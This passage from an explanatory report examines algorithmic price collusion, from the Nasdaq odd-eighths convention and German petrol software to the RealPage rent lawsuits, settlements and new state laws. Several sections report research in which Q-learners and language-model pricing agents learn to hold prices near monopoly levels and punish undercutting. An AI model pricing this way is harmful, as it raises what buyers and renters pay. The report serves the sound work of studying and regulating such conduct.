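The best-documented trading convention of this kind arose among human dealers on the US stock exchange Nasdaq. In the early 1990s, they could quote share prices in eighths of a dollar. *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie and Schultz, 1994) found that for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8.

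That left only quarters, so the gap between the best buying and selling prices was at least 25 cents instead of 12.5. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would lose at least $250 to the dealers instead of $125.

Newspapers reported the finding that NASDAQ dealers avoided odd-eighth quotes on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths much more often, and spreads fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. Almost all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft changed together.

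Dealers also shifted suddenly at other times. Christie and Schultz (1999), in *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, studied 67 stocks whose dealers started using odd eighths and 58 whose dealers stopped, and found that the change often took no more than a day. These shifts resemble the tipping points in the models of emergence.

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that the exchange's operator called the original study irresponsible and slanderous and said there were legitimate reasons for the wide spreads. Christie and Schultz said they had no conclusive proof of collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offers an innocent explanation based on preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer regardless of who quotes the best price. Dealers then gain little by quoting better prices. This could explain wide spreads,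 but it does not easily explain why they halved the day after a newspaper story.

Investigators later found direct evidence of how dealers maintained the convention. The US Justice Department alleged that firms taught new traders that quoting these shares in eighths was unprofessional. Some dealers refused to trade with those who broke the convention, and might tell them, "You're spoiling it for everybody." The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that the convention did not result from natural economic forces.

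The convention was therefore a norm backed by sanctions, and the sanctions depended on knowing who had broken it. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that dealers used the prices the convention told them to avoid more often, and narrowed spreads more, when they could quote anonymously. Their data come from after January 1997, when Nasdaq began to phase in rules that added quotes from private trading networks to its public display of best prices.

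Publicity may not work as quickly on software as it did on the dealers, who had reputations to protect and investigators to fear. A Q-learning program has no such concerns and would keep charging the same prices until its owner replaced it or somebody changed what it earned. Anonymity might transfer to software better, because a program cannot target a rival it cannot identify, although it could still respond to the market price.

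### How the effects compare with the simulations

The petrol study measures margins, so the simulated prices must be converted to margins for comparison. In the standard duopoly, the competitive margin is 0.473. The table shows how far margins rose above that level in the simulations and, in Germany, above the level in markets without adopters.

| Market | Rise in margin |
|---|---|
| **German markets where all stations adopted** | 28% to almost 40% |
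| **One fast and one slow seller, without collusion** | 25% |
| **GPT-4 agents with the undercutting prompt** | 46% |
| **Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment** | About 63% |
| **Monopoly price** | 96% |

The effect in Germany is smaller than in the main simulations of collusion and slightly larger than in the example with a fast and a slow seller, so we can't tell from its size whether the stations colluded. The comparison is also rough, because petrol stations face different demand from the simulated sellers and may have charged more than the competitive price before they adopted the software. If they did, the total rise above the competitive level would be larger than the measured effect.

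The simulations predict that a program needs a suitable partner to keep prices high. Consistent with this, the German margins rose only where every station had adopted pricing software. Prices on Amazon fell, which shows that software can also make sellers compete harder, at least until they find a way to avoid price wars.

### What market data cannot show

Researchers using market data can't read the sellers' programs or force a price cut. They have to infer the strategy from the prices, and different strategies can produce the same prices. A gas station that immediately matches a price cut may have learned to punish its rivals, may be following a rule its owner set, or may simply be competing for customers.

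The petrol data also contain no sales figures. The researchers could subtract wholesale prices and control for local conditions such as population and income, but they could not see how demand changed at each station. If drivers became less sensitive to price in the same places where stations adopted software, margins would have risen without collusion. The comparison between markets with one adopter and markets with two makes this explanation less likely but cannot rule it out.

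There seems to be no comparable field study of pricing agents built on language models, or of AI traders limiting their trading as they did in Dou and colleagues' simulations.

Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the pricing software that petrol stations use. It would show whether competing stations run the same program, which matters because a shared vendor could coordinate prices, as renters allege in the lawsuits against RealPage. Like Calvano and colleagues, they suggest testing programs in simulated markets, and they would flag those that respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy. The test would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, for instance by checking whether a program cuts its price further than short-term profit would justify.

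## Court cases and laws on shared pricing software

RealPage, a company in Texas, sells software that recommends rents to competing landlords across the United States. Governments and renters allege that the company designed a way of setting rents, gave it to these landlords and encouraged them to stick to it, whereas the German petrol stations may have learned to keep prices high by reacting to one another. If the allegations are true, the designed convention itself harmed renters by raising their rents.

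### What prosecutors say the software did

The federal government and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains its later settlement with the company, sets out the allegations. Landlords gave RealPage data their rivals could not normally see, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Two RealPage products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, collected this data from landlords' property management software and used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. A third product, Lease Rent Options (LRO), relied on data landlords entered themselves, which sometimes included private data about rivals.

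The software also contained rules, called guardrails, that allegedly pushed rents up. One guardrail set a floor and a ceiling based on competitors' data, but only the floor was strict. Suppose the range for one type of apartment is $1,800 to $2,200. If the model calculates a rent of $1,700, the software raises it to $1,800, but it can leave a calculated rent of $2,300 unchanged. When both results are equally common, the average recommendation is $2,050 instead of $2,000. If competitors also follow the software, the higher recommendations could then raise the floor for everyone.

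Recommendations affect rents only if landlords accept them. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) describes an allegation that RealPage used several strategies to get property managers to accept its recommendations automatically. RealPage also hosted meetings where, according to the complaint, competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

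The simulated sellers had to find a high price and a way to defend it, which took Q-learners hundreds of thousands of periods. Landlords who used shared pricing software could skip that search. It is less clear what would stop a landlord from undercutting the others, because the Justice Department describes no punishment for doing so. The alleged pressure to accept recommendations may have been enough to deter undercutting, or landlords may have trusted the software.

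RealPage denies wrongdoing. ProPublica reports that, according to its lawyer, the company thinks its data has helped to lower rents, fill apartments and increase competition. This is plausible in a weak market, where a landlord with good data can see demand falling and cut the rent before apartments stand empty. Prosecutors cite a landlord that said it had raised rents by more than 25 per cent within 11 months of adopting the software, ProPublica also reports. By itself, this is weak evidence that the software raised rents, because they might have risen anyway.

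### What happened to rents

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, tested both accounts with data on rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They relied on press releases, archived industry surveys and social media profiles to work out which management companies used pricing software. By the end of 2019, about a quarter of the buildings in their data used it.

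During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents and filled more apartments than comparable buildings without it. This supports RealPage's defence, at least for downturns. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, buildings with the software charged higher rents and filled fewer apartments than comparable buildings. That could mean the software responded faster to rising demand, or that it coordinated rents.

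Calder-Wang and Kim therefore looked at neighbourhoods where more landlords used the same software. In those neighbourhoods, landlords who used it charged higher rents and had lower occupancy. If the software only made rents more responsive, rents and occupancy should have moved in the same direction. But rising local costs could also explain the pattern, so they built a model of renters' choices in ten cities.

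In the model, a typical building that alone raises its rent by 1 per cent loses about 3.3 per cent of its demand, because renters can choose another building. If all the apartment buildings in the data raise their rents by 1 per cent, they lose only about 1.3 per cent of their combined demand. Landlords that maximise their joint profit will therefore charge more than landlords that each maximise their own.

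The researchers then calculated what the landlords' costs must have been under each assumption. Under the right one, the unexplained part of those costs should be unrelated to factors that affect only the landlord's markup, such as how closely a building resembles its rivals. A test statistic above 1.96 is significant evidence for joint profit maximisation:

| Landlords | Period | Test statistic |
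|---|---|---|
| **YieldStar users** | 2009–2017 | 2.93 |
| **LRO users** | 2009–2017 | 2.67 |
| **Users of either, after RealPage bought LRO** | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |

The test found no significant evidence that YieldStar users coordinated with LRO users before the takeover. This suggests that sharing a program mattered, because if separate programs had learned to collude with whatever rivals they faced, users of the two products should have coordinated too. However, the test does not rule out coordination between them.

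Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added an average of $25 a month to the rent of each affected apartment in 2019. Across about 4.2 million apartments, that comes to about $1.26 billion a year, although the paper gives $1.5 billion. The true cost may be higher, because landlords without the software can also charge more when their competitors do.

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger figure, $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*. This is not independent confirmation, because the Council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its estimates of how renters respond to prices from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper, which has since revised them. The Council set out to measure only the cost of coordination, and its *The Cost of Anticompetitive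 Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) notes that the software may make prices more efficient in other ways.

A PYMNTS article uses work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol to explain why the $25 estimate is fairly small. A nearly full building has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive rival. The two buildings therefore don't compete very hard, so coordination has less competition to remove.

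Shared software could still make collusion possible in markets where it would otherwise be unlikely. The Justice Department considers a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which runs from 0 to 10,000. Calder-Wang and Kim found that ownership of apartment buildings scored below 80 in all ten cities. When they grouped buildings by pricing software instead, Seattle scored almost 3,000. Hundreds of landlords who could not otherwise have organised a cartel might therefore set prices as if they were a few large ones.

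Calder-Wang and Kim did not have access to the software, so they cannot explain how any coordination arose. Someone may have programmed it to maximise joint profits, or it may have learned to do so. It may also have underestimated how many renters would leave after a price rise, which would be another case of collusion by mistake. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) add in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling data can change rents even when landlords compete. Economic tests can therefore give investigators a reason to look at the software, but cannot establish that anyone broke the law.

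### The federal settlement

RealPage and the Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May 2026, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reports. Under the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage admits nothing and the court makes no finding about the allegations. The main terms are:

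| Part of the service | What RealPage must do |
|---|---|
| **Live recommendations** | Use only public data and the landlord's own data, with narrow exceptions |
| **Training** | Use other landlords' private data only if it is at least 12 months old and not from a current lease |
| **Geography** | Train existing models on areas no smaller than a state, and new ones only on the whole country |
| **Floor and ceiling** | Let recommendations go as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
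| **Acceptance** | Let landlords set their own limits for automatic acceptance and reject any recommendation |
| **Meetings** | Stop discussions of pricing strategies and of trends based on private data |

In the earlier example, if the software can recommend $2,310, 5 per cent above the $2,200 ceiling, it must also be able to recommend $1,710, 5 per cent below the $1,800 floor. There is an exception for new buildings, which have no rental history. RealPage may supplement a new building's data with private data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area, but only until the new building has two years of its own data.

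The settlement is an enforced rule. A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months. The Justice Department can inspect the company's code, much as Calvano and colleagues proposed for suspected algorithmic collusion. If RealPage breaks the terms, the department can ask the court to hold it in contempt. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

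These terms are easier to enforce than a ban on high rents, because the monitor can check the software's data and features without estimating a competitive rent. But RealPage could comply while rents stayed high. Public data includes asking rents, discounts and the number of apartments available. The Q-learners in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed only each other's posted prices to collude, so removing private data would not stop programs from learning to do the same. Competing landlords can also keep using the same models.

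RealPage can also cite the settlement in its defence. Its lawyer said the Justice Department had shown a willingness to "bless the legality" of the company's product changes, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. If other companies treat the terms as a guide to safe pricing software, they may remove private data and assume that any resulting rents are lawful.

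### What the other cases have settled

The states that sued alongside the federal government are still pursuing their own claims. In September 2026, they argued that the federal government's deal with RealPage did not make those claims moot, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Illinois Attorney General announced on 2 October that the court had refused to dismiss the case. That ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true.

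Some landlords have settled. WSOC-TV reports that Greystar, one of the largest in the country, settled with several states for $7 million. LivCor also agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents, according to the Illinois Attorney General. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed settlement with a third landlord, Willow Bridge.

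A federal court in Tennessee combined separate class actions brought by renters. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved the settlements, citing a filing of 15 October. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, gives the exact amount as $359,925,000. It lists landlords and property managers, but not RealPage, as the settling defendants. These defendants deny wrongdoing, and according to the website, the court has not decided who is right. The class covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025.

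The fund is probably small compared with what landlords would have earned by coordinating. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month held throughout the class period, renters of the 4.2 million apartments would have overpaid by about $8.9 billion, and the fund would return 4 per cent of it. The settling companies did not manage all those apartments, but even if they managed only a quarter of them, the fund would cover about 16 per cent of the overcharge on that quarter. US antitrust law allows private plaintiffs who win at trial to recover three times their losses, but defendants can often settle for much less when the outcome is uncertain. On these figures, a landlord that expected only a settlement like this one would still gain by coordinating.

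The private settlements also limit what some states can recover. In July 2026, the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington could seek fines and court orders but not bring claims on behalf of their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The District of Columbia also has a case in its own court. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in that case has cancelled the March 2027 date for its jury trial.

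### Why the law needs an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Charging a high price does not violate it, and neither does independently deciding to match a rival's price. Prosecutors in the RealPage case therefore had to allege an agreement, and they claimed that landlords had agreed to share private data and use software that aligned their pricing. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for this kind of software, under a different section of the act.

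Each landlord signed a contract with RealPage, not with the other landlords. Lawyers call this arrangement a hub and spokes, and they often dispute whether the spokes also agreed with one another. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. The allegations against RealPage go further because they include features that pushed rents up and the pooling of confidential data.

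Sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high are even harder to prosecute, since there may be no contract, message or shared data to use as evidence. If two shops used pricing agents like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment without discussing it, each could truthfully say that it had only told its software to make a profit.

Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, argue that regulators should look at prompts as well as data and code. They ran two Gemini agents in a Cournot market with two products. With a prompt about efficiency, each agent took over one product within two rounds. With a prompt about beating the competitor, the agents had only partly specialised by round five. The article does not report prices or profits, so the split may not have harmed buyers. Making firms disclose their pricing prompts, as Jain and Kiran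 propose, would still give investigators useful evidence, given how much a single sentence changed prices in Fish and colleagues' experiment.

### What California and New York changed

Two state laws passed in 2025 address shared software directly. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more people that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. A company breaks the law if it uses or distributes such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, or if it coerces someone into adopting the recommended price. The law does not distinguish between private and public data.

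AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust law. A plaintiff has to describe facts that make an agreement plausible, but no longer has to rule out that the firms acted independently. This helps plaintiffs in algorithmic pricing cases because outsiders rarely know how the software works until a court orders the company to disclose it. The plaintiff must still prove an agreement or coercion to win.

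New York's law applies only to residential rents but goes further. It covers software that collects data such as rents or occupancy from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations, the law treats this as an illegal agreement not to compete, so prosecutors do not have to show that the landlords made a deal with each other. The law also applies to the software's suppliers and makes no exception for public data.

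RealPage challenged the New York law as a restriction on free speech. By the end of September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan had temporarily blocked the law, finding the company "marginally" likely to win its free speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state's attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*. If the ruling stands, states may find it easier to regulate the data used to produce a price recommendation, or the act of charging the recommended price, than the recommendation itself.

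As designed rules for a market, these measures act on different things:

| Rule | What it mainly restricts | Could it reach separate programs that learn to collude? |
|---|---|---|
| **Sherman Act, Section 1** | Agreements between firms | Only with proof of an agreement |
| **RealPage settlement** | Private data and product features | No |
| **California's AB 325** | Shared algorithms combined with an agreement or coercion | No, unless they count as a shared algorithm and the firms agreed or used coercion |
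| **New York's rent law** | Shared rent software that collects landlords' data | No |

None of these cases or laws makes a high price illegal in itself. They would therefore not cover the Q-learners in the standard duopoly, or the resetting rules on Amazon if each seller chose its rule independently.

Language models make it less clear what counts as "shared" software. If two competing shops use the same company's model and each gives it the other's public prices, California's definition of a common algorithm might cover them, since both use one method that relies on competitors' data. But without an agreement or coercion, neither shop would have broken the new rules, even if both agents settled on the monopoly price. If the shops used models from different companies, it would be difficult to argue even that they used a common algorithm.

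Rules based on outcomes, such as damages that grow with the overcharge or an audit of regret, could apply to all these sellers. A court or regulator would then have to estimate the competitive price, which it can usually avoid when the law requires proof of an agreement.
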